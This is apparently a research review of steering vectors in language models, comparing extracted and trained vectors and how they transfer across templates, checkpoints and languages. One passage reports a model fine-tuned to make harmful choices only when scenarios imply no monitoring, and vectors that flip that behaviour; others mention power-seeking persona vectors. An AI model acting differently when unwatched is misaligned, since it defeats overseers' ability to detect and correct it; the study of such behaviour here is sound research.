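Extracted and trained vectors should fail for different reasons, because extraction copies the model's activations while training searches for a vector that lowers the loss. An extracted vector includes whatever its prompts had in common, whether or not it helps with the task, which is probably why the multiple-choice vectors of Opiełka and colleagues made the model produce an opening bracket. Training doesn't reinforce components that fail to lower the loss, and weight decay, which shrinks the vector slightly at each step, tends to remove them. Trained vectors might therefore contain less irrelevant material and carry over better.

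The opposite expectation is just as reasonable. If every training prompt uses the same template, a component that works only in that template lowers the loss as well as one that works everywhere. Suppose a vector has a general component $g$ and a component $q$ that helps only after the word "Answer:". Its effect on the right answer is

$$g + 2q \;\text{ in the training template}, \qquad g \;\text{ in a new one}$$

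Many vectors have an effect of 1 in training. Weight decay favours the shortest, $g = 0.2$, $q = 0.4$, whose effect in the new template is only 0.2. The vector $g = 1$, $q = 0$ would have carried over perfectly, but it is more than twice as long and no better on the training prompts. Training on both templates at once would solve the problem, because only $g = 1$, $q = 0$ has an effect of 1 in both. This is consistent with results for the trained method DIAL, which declined over long conversations but declined less once its training prompts included unrelated earlier turns.

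The blog post *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models* describes possible examples of such by-products. It reports training vectors for every layer of Qwen3-4B-Base to make the model behave like an assistant, using the objective of predicting whole conversations, including the user's messages. More training data made the model worse at ending its own turn, and the post suggests that the vectors may have been partly learning to write the user's messages. At three times their normal strength, the vectors also tended to make the model answer in Spanish, which assistant behavior doesn't require, though the excessive strength alone may explain this.

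### Accuracy in the setting where the vector was trained

The main evidence for trained vectors is the accuracies that Yang and colleagues report on seven tasks. Three are word tasks: naming a country's capital, giving a word's first letter in upper case, and giving a word's antonym. The other four are classification tasks: identifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), identifying the type of a question (TREC), and judging whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI and RTE).

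Each task had a single template, such as a word followed by "Answer:". For antonyms, the experimenters trained on 240 word pairs, validated on 160 more and tested on another 400. Training ran for at most ten rounds of up to 100 examples each, stopping early if validation accuracy had not improved for two rounds. The experimenters kept the best vector. The extracted vectors came from prompts with eight demonstrations.

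The table shows average accuracy over the seven tasks for Llama-3.1-8B, in per cent.

| Where the vectors are added | Task vector | Function vector | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, layer 16 | 37.8 | 37.3 | 83.5 |
| Fourth token, layer 16 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 78.4 |
| Last five tokens, layer 16 | 18.0 | 31.9 | 86.4 |
| Last token, every fourth layer | 19.2 | 6.1 | 82.4 |
| Last five tokens, every fourth layer | 18.2 | 0.4 | 51.4 |
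| Last token, layer 16, after eight demonstrations | 56.1 | 74.8 | 84.6 |

A trained vector on a zero-shot prompt does better than eight real demonstrations without a vector, which give slightly under 80%. In four other Llama models, the trained vector at the last token of the middle layer also scored 31 to 43 points higher than the better of the two extracted vectors. In three models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, trained vectors scored between 75.6% and 81.4%, compared with 2.5% to 14.8% without a vector.

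Some of the gap comes from the setup. Layer 16 is halfway up the model, whereas Todd and colleagues added function vectors about a third of the way up. But the choice of layer can't explain all of it, because Yang and colleagues also tried every layer in turn and the trained vector was ahead at each one. The low scores for function vectors added at several layers at once are less informative. The experimenters added a copy of the same vector at each layer, which multiplies its strength, while training can adjust each vector to the others.

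None of these figures measures portability, because Yang and colleagues trained new vectors for every row. The 78.4% in the second row shows that some vector works at the fourth token, but not that the first row's vector would work there. Likewise, the last row's vector was trained on prompts that contained demonstrations, so a vector trained on zero-shot prompts might give a quite different result when added to a prompt with examples.

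In the fifth row, every combination of layer and position has its own trained vector. That leaves many more parameters to fit, yet accuracy falls to 51.4%. Yang and colleagues trace the drop to the three word tasks and think the vectors overfit. The test prompts used the same template as the training prompts and differed only in their words. If the vectors can overfit to the training words, they could presumably also overfit to a template that never varies.

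Trained vectors also do well at a less constrained task. Yang and colleagues used a dataset of choices between rewards to train a vector that makes the model prefer a small reward now to a larger one later. A language model rated the answers, and the trained vector scored higher than both extracted vectors and real demonstrations. Again, the test questions were of the same kind as the training questions.

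### Label words or a skill

Yang and colleagues transferred a trained vector in only one experiment. They trained it on SNLI, where the answer is "true", "maybe" or "false", and added it unchanged to prompts for the other six tasks.

| Target task | Possible answers | Accuracy with the SNLI vector |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | "true" or "false" | 46.2% |
| Country to capital | A city | 1.3% |
| First letter as a capital | A letter | 0.7% |
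| Antonym | A word | 0.0% |
| Sentiment | "positive" or "negative" | 0.0% |
| Type of question | Six types | 0.0% |

RTE was the only task the vector appeared to carry over to. The result shows that the vector still made the model answer with one of RTE's two valid answers. It gives no evidence that the vector helped the model choose between them, because guessing would score about 50%.

However, the SNLI vector may sometimes have made the model answer "maybe", which is always wrong in RTE. If the model had answered "maybe" a quarter of the time, its accuracy on the remaining questions would have been 62%, which is better than guessing. The paper does not report how often the model gave each answer, so this remains possible.

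Yang and colleagues conclude that a trained vector generalises only to tasks with overlapping labels. Their evidence is a vector trained on capitals, which scored no higher than 9.4% on any other task. The conclusion is plausible, but besides sharing labels, SNLI and RTE both ask whether one sentence follows from another, and their templates differ only in the words "or maybe". One could hardly choose an easier target, so an accuracy near the level of guessing is a poor result. To test whether the labels matter most, one could keep RTE's questions and change its answers to "yes" and "no".

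The zeros elsewhere in the table don't count against the vector. An entailment vector doesn't need to make the model name capitals, and it would be less useful for steering if it did.

This example also shows a weakness of retained gain. Suppose a model scored 0% on RTE without a vector, because it never answered "true" or "false", and 80% with a vector trained on RTE. The moved vector's 46% accuracy would then give a retained gain of 46/80, or 0.58, even though the vector only got the model to answer "true" or "false". For tasks with a few fixed answers, a fairer baseline is the accuracy of a model that guesses among them.

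A different experiment in the paper suggests that supplying the words is much of what a trained vector does for classification. Using the sentiment task, the experimenters fitted a matrix $W$ that predicts how a vector injected at a given layer changes the model's final state. They then built a new vector from the matrix and the two label words:

$$\hat\theta \;\propto\; W^{\top}\big(u_{\text{positive}} + u_{\text{negative}}\big)$$

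Here $u_{\text{positive}}$ and $u_{\text{negative}}$ are the directions in the final state that raise the scores of those words. The new vector, scaled to the length of the trained one, is designed to raise both labels' scores together. It contains no information about which reviews are positive, but it still worked about as well as the trained vector at most layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

So the model can apparently judge the sentiment on its own once it has the two words to choose between. This evidence is not fully independent, because Yang and colleagues fitted $W$ on noisy copies of the trained vector. Vectors trained at late layers provide more direct evidence. When the researchers translated one from layer 24 of Llama-3-8B into vocabulary tokens, the top ten were all forms of "positive" and "negative".

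A vector like this should still work if the wording around a review changes, as long as the labels stay the same. It would probably work badly if the labels became "good" and "bad", and even worse if they became letters. Trained vectors may therefore have the same weakness as function vectors, which also depend on the form of the answer.

Word tasks are different because they don't have a short list of labels. Yang and colleagues trained one vector to translate English words into French and another to turn masculine words into feminine ones, then added the two. For inputs such as "actor", the sum produced answers such as "actrice" more often than real demonstrations did. Neither vector had been trained on this combination, so each must carry something that works outside its own training task. The test doesn't show whether this would hold in another template.

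### Reusing trained vectors in related models

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* has the best data on moving trained vectors between checkpoints. Its vectors come from reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The model samples several answers to each problem, and an automatic checker gives each one a reward. Training then follows the gradient

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,(r(x,y) - b(x))\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

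where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to problem $x$, $b(x)$ is the average reward for that problem, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the answer. Answers with above-average rewards become more likely. The researchers trained one vector for each layer.

The researchers moved each full set of vectors between the base, post-trained and mathematics versions of the same model. The first two columns of numbers give average percentage accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, and the others give retained gains.

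| Model receiving the vectors | No vectors | Own vectors | From base | From post-trained | From mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | 0.5 | 22.7 | – | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, post-trained | 13.4 | 23.8 | 0.94 | – | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 11.3 | 34.1 | 0.36 | 0.21 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 12.0 | 36.4 | – | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, post-trained | 35.8 | 38.9 | 0.55 | – | −0.34 |
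| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 14.3 | 42.8 | 0.32 | 0.05 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.9 | 9.2 | – | 0.28 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, post-trained | 3.3 | 21.8 | 0.74 | – | – |

The mean fraction of the gain kept over the 14 moves is 0.37. Most moves kept some of the gain, but few kept more than half. The row for the post-trained Qwen2.5-7B is the least reliable because that model's own vectors add only three points, so its −0.34 is a loss of about one point.

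In all three families, vectors carried over better from the base model to the post-trained one than in the other direction. This may be because the post-trained model keeps most of what a base vector relies on, while a vector from the post-trained model may rely on something the base model never learned. By contrast, Davidson and colleagues' instruction vectors often worked well when moved from the post-trained model to the base model.

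The extracted vectors that Luo, Darrell and Bar moved into vision-language models kept all of their gain. It would be wrong to credit extraction with the difference, because those vectors had to make a model name a capital or a colour, while the trained vectors have to improve a long chain of reasoning. The trained vectors also act at every layer.

#### The same vectors under another template

An appendix contains what may be the clearest evidence that trained vectors depend on their template. The researchers trained the base Llama's vectors with a plain-text template that describes an assistant who thinks first and then answers. In the main experiment, the post-trained Llama used the same template, and the base model's vectors raised its accuracy from 3.3% to 17.0%. With a different template, for step-by-step reasoning and a final answer in a box, the post-trained model scored 11.8% without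 vectors and 11.7% with them. The retained gain fell from 0.74 to −0.01.

The vectors and the receiving model are the same in both cases, so the template must cause the difference. The result is similar in the other direction. Vectors trained in the post-trained model with the plain-text template raised the base model's accuracy from 0.9% to 3.2%, but vectors trained with the other template left it at 0.9%.

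The post-trained model scores very low with the plain-text template, so much of what the vectors add there may be help in handling that template, which is useless once the template changes. This is what one would expect if training fits the vectors to whatever their training prompts require, although two templates and one pair of models are limited evidence. The researchers did not test an extracted vector with the same change of template.

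#### Gains that come from less randomness

The scores also depend on how the model picks its words. The researchers sampled each token in proportion to its probability, which often leads a model into mistakes. When the post-trained Llama with the boxed-answer template always takes the most probable token instead, its accuracy rises from 11.7% to 21.5% without any vector. Its own vectors bring it to 25.8% with sampling. In principle, about 70% of that gain could come from making the model less random:

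$$\frac{21.5 - 11.7}{25.8 - 11.7} \approx 0.70$$

For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, the corresponding share is 37%. A transferred vector that only made the receiving model more decisive would therefore appear to carry over some mathematical skill. Repeating the transfers without random sampling would rule this out.

#### Personas, and a Chinese version of the model

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, also tried trained vectors in other fine-tuned models. Their training data consist of questions $q$, each with one response $r_T$ that shows a behaviour and one response $r_O$ that shows its opposite. At each step they set $d$ to 1 or −1 at random and adjust the vector $v$ to lower

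$$-\log \sigma\!\left(d\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(r_T \mid q, dv)}{\pi(r_T \mid q)} - \log\frac{\pi(r_O \mid q, dv)}{\pi(r_O \mid q)}\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. The fractions compare the probability of a response with and without the vector. Adding $v$ thus makes the behaviour more likely relative to its opposite, and subtracting $v$ makes it less likely.

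The behaviours were personas such as seeking wealth or power. In Llama-2-7B-chat, adding the power-seeking vector raised the average rating of the answers from 1.67 to 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 4, and subtracting it lowered the rating to 1.20. The researchers then used the Llama vectors in two other models. One was Vicuna-7B, which was fine-tuned separately from Llama 2, not from the chat model. The other was a version of Llama-2-7B-chat with LoRA fine-tuning on Chinese instructions, which they tested on questions translated into Chinese, so both the checkpoint and the language changed.

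Cao and colleagues describe the transfer as strong in both cases. They show the results in a chart and describe transferring only their own trained vectors. One can't calculate the better kind of retained gain without vectors trained in the receiving models, or tell whether training helped without extracted vectors for comparison.

In the original model, the trained vectors could shift the personas over a wider range than the two extracted baselines. But one baseline was extracted from multiple-choice questions that ended in a letter, while the test used open questions. That baseline therefore had to carry over to a new format, whereas the trained vectors had been trained on open questions. The other baseline came from free-form text, which makes it a fairer comparison, and it also did worse than the trained vectors.

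Language also seems to affect how well trained vectors carry over. *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) moved an optimised vector from one language to another. The vector worked better the more similarly the model represented the two languages, and it was most effective when the test data resembled the training data. Xue and colleagues' extracted emotion vectors in Qwen, by contrast, lost little effectiveness in any of five languages, but the labels and instructions were always the same English ones.

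### Training on one example

A vector trained on a single template may overfit to that template's quirks, and one trained on a single example should be even more likely to overfit. In 2025, two researchers tested how far single-example vectors generalise. They took one prompt and adjusted a vector until the model was very likely to continue the prompt with a chosen text, or very unlikely to continue it with an unwanted one.

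One test examines how a model recovers from a false statement. If post-trained Gemma-2-2B begins its answer by calling Albert Einstein a musician, it usually goes on with "Just kidding!" and corrects itself. Vectors trained on one example removed such phrases from every generated continuation, but the model still switched to the truth, now without any warning. An extracted vector had the same effect, so training had no clear advantage in this test.

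The example also shows that a vector can do only what its objective specifies. Making one phrase unlikely is easy to specify and generalises well, but it doesn't necessarily change the tendency that produces the phrase.

Another test comes closer to comparing the two kinds of vector on unfamiliar prompts. It uses a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to choose a harmful option in fictional scenarios, but only when the scenario implies that nobody is monitoring the model. The challenge is to control the model in unmonitored scenarios with a vector made only from monitored ones. The same researchers had tried a vector extracted by contrasting activations. Both adding and subtracting it produced the harmful choice, so it did not correspond to a single direction that controls the choice.

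The best vector trained on one monitored scenario did better. Adding it changed the model's choice in 93.4% of monitored scenarios, and subtracting it changed the choice in 83.4% of unmonitored ones. In the two cases where the vector pushed towards the model's existing choice, the choice changed only 1.1% and 15.9% of the time.

This favours training, but by less than the figures suggest. The figures are for the best of several vectors, judged on the test scenarios themselves, and results varied with the training example. Different teams made the extracted and trained vectors, and the trained ones come from only one of the testbed's models. In a separate test on refusals, vectors trained on one request also affected many others, but how well this worked depended heavily on the request.

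### A matched test

No published study seems to score trained vectors and vectors taken from in-context examples on the same unseen templates, languages or checkpoints. The comparisons so far differ in data, layer, strength or task, and most test whether only one kind of vector transfers. A matched test would hold these fixed and vary only the method of making the vector.

1. For each task, divide the labelled pairs into three parts: one for making vectors, one for choosing settings and one for testing. Use the first part both as demonstrations for extraction and as training examples.
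2. In every setting, make one extracted vector and one trained vector for the last token of the same layer. Repeat with five random draws of demonstrations and five training runs.
3. Scale both vectors to the same length. Try a few lengths and choose among them with the second part of the data, using only the setting that the vector came from.
4. Inject each vector, unchanged, in every other setting.
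5. Do the same with a random vector of equal length and with a vector for a different task.

The third step matters because training can increase a vector's strength as well as improve its direction. Some methods, such as the one in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), learn the strength together with the vector. If the two vectors differ in length, a difference in accuracy could come from either length or direction.

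The results for each kind of vector would go in a table like this one, with rows for where the vector comes from and columns for where it is used.

| Source | "Q:" and "A:" | Arrow | French input | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Q:" and "A:" | Own vector | Wording | Language | Checkpoint |
| Arrow | Wording | Own vector | Wording and language | Wording and checkpoint |
| French input | Language | Wording and language | Own vector | Language and checkpoint |
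| Post-trained model | Checkpoint | Wording and checkpoint | Language and checkpoint | Own vector |

Unless otherwise noted in the table, prompts are in English with "Q:" and "A:", and the model is the base model. Yang and colleagues measured the diagonal for positions and layers. Nadaf measured a larger block for wording, but only for extracted vectors.

Comparing methods by retained gain can be ambiguous because each method has its own denominator. Suppose a model scores 10% in the target setting without a vector. A vector trained in that setting raises accuracy to 80%, and one trained elsewhere and moved there raises it to 50%. For extracted vectors, the corresponding figures are 45% and 40%. The retained gains are 40/70, or 0.57, for training and 30/35, or 0.86, for extraction. The extracted vector loses less in the move, but the trained vector still gives more right answers. A study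 should report both the accuracies and the ratio, since the accuracies matter more to someone who wants to use the vector and the ratio matters more to someone who wants to know whether it represents the task in general.

It should also leave out tasks on which a method's own vector hardly works. For some analyses, Nadaf kept only tasks where the average accuracy of same-template vectors was above 10%. A threshold on how much the vector improves accuracy would be safer here, because a model can pass an accuracy threshold without help from the vector.

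If training fits the quirks of its prompts, trained vectors should score high on the diagonal and lose much more than extracted ones when only the wording changes. If extraction captures too much that is specific to its prompts, the extracted vectors should lose more, especially in an added column for multiple-choice questions. An extra comparison could test the remedy in the two-component example by training one vector on "Q:" and "A:" prompts together with arrow prompts, averaging the vectors extracted from the same two templates, and testing the trained vector and the average on a third template.

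None of this would take much computing. Yang and colleagues needed 58 seconds to train and evaluate a vector for the sentiment task in Llama 2 7B. At that rate, five training runs for each of 12 tasks in four settings would take about four hours on a single H200 chip, not counting extraction and testing the transferred vectors.

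## Can one predict whether a vector will carry over?

Testing whether a vector carries over takes labelled examples from the new setting, so it would be useful to predict the result from the vector alone. One might expect vectors from two templates to work in each other's template if they point in nearly the same direction. Nadaf tested this on 12 tasks with eight templates per task, comparing the cosine similarity of each pair of vectors with the accuracy when a vector from one template was used in the other.

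### Similar direction is a poor guide

Nadaf fitted a regression of the form

$$\text{accuracy} = a_{\text{task}} + b\,\cos(v_{\text{source}}, v_{\text{target}}) + \text{error}$$

where $a_{\text{task}}$ is a separate constant for each task. The constants alone explain 40% to 59% of the variance in accuracy, depending on the model. Adding cosine similarity explains at most another 1.1 percentage points. Its coefficient is positive in all six models but small: a cosine higher by 0.1 goes with an accuracy 1.2 to 2.4 points higher.

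The task constants are also of little use for prediction, because each one reflects the results of transfers that Nadaf had already tested for that task. They can't help predict whether a vector for a new task will carry over.

Nadaf also counted the cases in which two vectors had a cosine above 0.8 but accuracy after the move was below 0.4. Base Llama-3.1-8B has 6,657 such cases out of 10,752, a total that counts each of the model's 672 ordered pairs of templates once for each of the 16 layers tested. Many of these layers are late ones, where an injected vector has little effect, so two nearly parallel vectors can both fail there even if the move loses no accuracy.

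The threshold of 0.4 also adds apparent failures, because on six of the 12 tasks base Llama averages less than 0.4 even with a vector from the same template at its best layer and strength. A narrower count of 4,616 cases leaves out source templates whose vectors score below 0.1 on their own template, but it still includes any vector that scores 0.3 on both its own template and a new one.

The regression has a different weakness, which is that cosine seems to vary too little to explain much of the variation in accuracy. Nadaf's counts imply that between 59% and 90% of all pairs in each model have a cosine above 0.8. Larger differences in direction may be more informative, since the function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly orthogonal and the multiple-choice ones often steered badly.

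There is some evidence from models that control robots that one can predict whether steering will carry over. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) steers such models away from the directions their activations take in failed attempts. Steering from one task tended to help more on another when these directions overlapped more, with correlations of 0.30 and 0.49 on two benchmarks. Overlap therefore accounts for only about 9% and 24% of the variance in how much the steering helped, which is too little to replace testing it on the new task.

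Other properties of the vector are no better at predicting whether it will carry over. In Nadaf's study, the correlation between a vector's length and its accuracy after transfer was between −0.09 and 0.13. Translating a vector into the vocabulary tokens it favours doesn't help either, because vectors with over 90% accuracy mostly gave meaningless fragments such as "deo" and "aday".

### A correlation that came from mixing tasks

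An earlier study by Nadaf found that more similar vectors transferred worse, with a correlation of −0.572 in base Llama-3.1-8B. The study covered only three tasks, and the table shows why its result was misleading.

| Task | Accuracy in the original template | Correlation between cosine and transfer | Cases with high cosine and low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.573 | −0.152 | 10 |
| Capitalise | 0.000 | −0.099 | 178 |
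| Reverse the sentiment | 0.021 | +0.253 | 250 |
| All three together | – | −0.572 | 438 |

The capitalising and sentiment vectors were very similar across templates and almost never worked, while the antonym vectors were less similar and often worked. A line drawn through all the points therefore slopes downwards, although no single task shows a similar slope, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. When Nadaf separated the data by task and layer, only one of the 48 groups had a significant negative correlation.

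Nadaf suggests that the failed vectors were alike because they mostly contained traces of the prompts' wording, which varied little between templates. The study doesn't test this directly.

In the larger study, the same model capitalised 41% of words with vectors from new templates that name the task, so the earlier zero was not a fixed limit of the model. A vector that fails in its original setting has no effect to carry over, but a vector from another template may still work.

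### What predicts transfer better

In the larger study, a vector's accuracy in its original template correlates with its accuracy in other templates at 0.80 to 0.93, depending on the model. For capital cities in base Llama, four of the eight templates gave vectors that scored 84% to 88% in the template they came from, while the vector from "{X}'s capital city is" scored 22%, which makes it a poor choice to store.

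These correlations pool all the tasks, so they have the same weakness as the misleading negative correlation. Plural vectors work well almost everywhere and word-reversal vectors almost nowhere, which would produce a high correlation even if home accuracy didn't help in choosing between plural vectors. It's also unclear which pairs the correlations cover. For four of the six models, the reported number of pairs equals the narrower count of high-cosine failures, which may be a copying error. Home accuracy is still worth measuring because it can rule out a vector before anyone tries to transfer it.

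Whether the model can already do the task also matters, as the correlation with its zero-shot accuracy suggested. The type of task is a less reliable guide. Before running the experiments, Nadaf predicted that vectors for capitalising would score at most 5% and those for plurals 30% to 50%, but they averaged 47% and 96% over six models. Vectors for the same task, naming a word's category (such as "fruit" for "apple"), scored 9% in base Llama and 90% in base Gemma.

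A model's activations may show earlier that a vector will work poorly. Yang and colleagues cite two studies in which task vectors worked better when the model's states for a task were easier to separate from its states for other tasks. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) shows an extreme case in a small model trained from scratch on linear functions. With one input format, the state at the arrow was nearly the same whichever function the examples showed, so a vector taken there could hold little information about the function.

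### Tasks that a single vector represents poorly

If an injected vector acts like a single demonstration, as Dong and colleagues conjecture, it should fail on tasks that one demonstration can't specify. They analyse a simplified transformer, in which a demonstration with input $x$ and output $y$ amounts to the matrix $W = yx^{\top}$, up to scale. The answer to a query $q$ is then

$$Wq = y\,(x^{\top}q)$$

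so every answer is a multiple of $y$. Now suppose a task must turn $p$ into $r$ and also $r$ into $p$. Both must be multiples of $y$, so $r = cp$ for some number $c$. Since $Wp = cp$, applying $W$ to $r$ gives $c^2p$, which has to equal $p$. The only solutions are $c = 1$, which copies the input, and $c = -1$, which reverses its sign.

Real models are not linear, so the proof doesn't show what they can do. Dong and colleagues tested them on prompts that mix a task with its inverse, such as "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →". The table gives accuracies for Llama 7B with ten demonstrations.

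| Task | Vector, one way | Vector, other way | Vector, both ways mixed | Demonstrations, both ways mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Singular and plural | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| English and French | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Present and past tense | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.52 |

Changing case gives the clearest evidence. The model does the mixed task perfectly with real demonstrations. With the vector, it gives the right letter but gets the case right only about half the time. The other tasks are weaker evidence because accuracy with demonstrations also falls.

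Vectors did much better on copying letters (0.98) and on antonyms (0.73, against 0.83 with demonstrations). These are the two exceptions the theory allows, if reversing a sign corresponds to taking an opposite. But the antonym result has a simpler explanation. The instruction is the same whichever word of the pair comes first, so the model doesn't have to infer the direction.

Dong and colleagues also injected a different vector at each arrow in prompts with one to four demonstrations. In Llama 13B, this raised accuracy on two-way tasks by only 1.3 to 2.1 points over a single vector. A user who needs both directions would probably do better to store two one-way vectors and choose between them based on the input.

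If a vector made with one method does poorly on a task, a vector made with another method may still work. When Xiong and colleagues had Qwen3-8B delete repeated letters from a sequence, a task vector scored 9.4%, a function vector 57.0% and real demonstrations 76.6%. Both kinds of vector scored only 2.3% in each of their two Llama models.

### Averaging over several templates

A simple model helps to explain why similar vectors may fail and when mixing templates might help. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a fit to data. Write the vector from template $k$ as

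$$v_k = t + f_k + n_k$$

where $t$ represents the task, $f_k$ whatever the template adds, and $n_k$ noise from the particular demonstrations. Let $t$ and $f_k$ have length 2 and $n_k$ length 1, all at right angles to one another. The vector then has length $\sqrt{4+4+1} = 3$, and its cosine similarity with the task part is 2/3, or 0.67.

Averaging the vectors from $K$ templates leaves $t$ unchanged. If the format parts are also at right angles to each other, they partly cancel, and their average has length $2/\sqrt{K}$. The noise shrinks to $1/\sqrt{K}$, so the cosine with the task part becomes

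$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{4 + 5/K}}$$

But templates often share something, such as asking for one English word. Suppose each format part still has length 2 but combines a shared piece of length 1.6 with a separate piece of length 1.2. Then only the separate piece shrinks.

| Templates averaged | Cosine with the task part, separate formats | Cosine with the task part, partly shared formats |
|---|---|---|
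| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.78 |

Averaging more prompts from one template would remove only the noise, which would raise the cosine to at most 0.71. Xiong and colleagues found that increasing the number of averaged prompts from 8 to 32 in Llama-3.1-8B raised a task vector's accuracy only from 87.5% to 88.3% at capitalising and from 5.5% to 6.3% at reversing a list. These small gains fit this explanation, but they would also occur if noise was never the problem.

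The same numbers show why cosine similarity can mislead. Two vectors that share the task part but have separate formats have a cosine of 4/9, or 0.44. Two vectors with partly shared formats and no task part have a higher cosine, 2.56/5 or 0.51, even though they can't do the task.

Averaging can't solve the problem when formats need different answers. If half the templates require "sweet" and half require the letter of the right option, the average mixes the two answer instructions equally, and adding more templates of both kinds doesn't change that. Removing both instructions isn't enough, because the model would then lack an instruction for how to answer. Concept vectors are more consistent across formats but mostly need demonstrations in the prompt. Keeping the concept separate from the answer instruction may work better, as a similar separation did for translation, where one set of heads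 carried over between languages and another selected the language.

Published tests tend to evaluate each template separately. For example, *Soft Head Selection for Injecting ICL-Derived Task Embeddings* (2025) tests five templates this way and reports average accuracies of 89.0% to 91.2% over 57 tasks. These results show that the method works with all five templates, but not whether a vector from several of them would work better on a sixth than a vector from one.

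Nadaf's vectors could be used to test directly whether averaging across templates helps a vector carry over. One could average the vectors from seven templates, inject the result in the eighth, and compare it with the seven vectors used singly, repeating this with each template as the eighth. The average and each single vector should come from the same total number of extraction prompts, so that the average doesn't benefit merely from more data. The test is also worth repeating without the vectors that don't work even on the template they came from, since these may contribute information about format and little else.

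### Checks before reuse

None of these predictors is good enough to replace a small test in the new setting. Five scores cover the main ways a result can mislead. The accuracies here are made up.

| Check | Accuracy | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| New setting, no vector | 12% | How much the model does unaided |
| Original setting, with the vector | 70% | Whether there is anything to carry over |
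| New setting, moved vector | 41% | Whether the moved vector helps |
| New setting, vector made there | 62% | How much any such vector can achieve there |
| New setting, random vector of equal length | 15% | How much comes from disturbing the model at all |

The vector's score in its original setting should come first, alongside the baseline for that setting. If the vector adds almost nothing there, it's better to change the template or the recipe than to test whether the vector carries over. In this example, the moved vector adds 29 points and a new one adds 50, so the retained gain is 0.58. The random vector adds only three points, so it explains little of the improvement. If the random vector had scored 38%, the moved vector would have shown almost no benefit of its own.

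If the vector made in the new setting reached only 15%, the problem would be that setting or the method used to make the vector, not the transfer.

The layer and strength should come from the original setting. Nadaf found that steering lowered accuracy below the zero-shot baseline in at most 1% of cases, but it may do more harm when the layer and strength can't be tuned for each test.

All the scores in the new setting should come from the same prompts, preferably a few hundred. With 400 prompts, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 points. Several random vectors are better than one, because a single one may help or hurt by chance.
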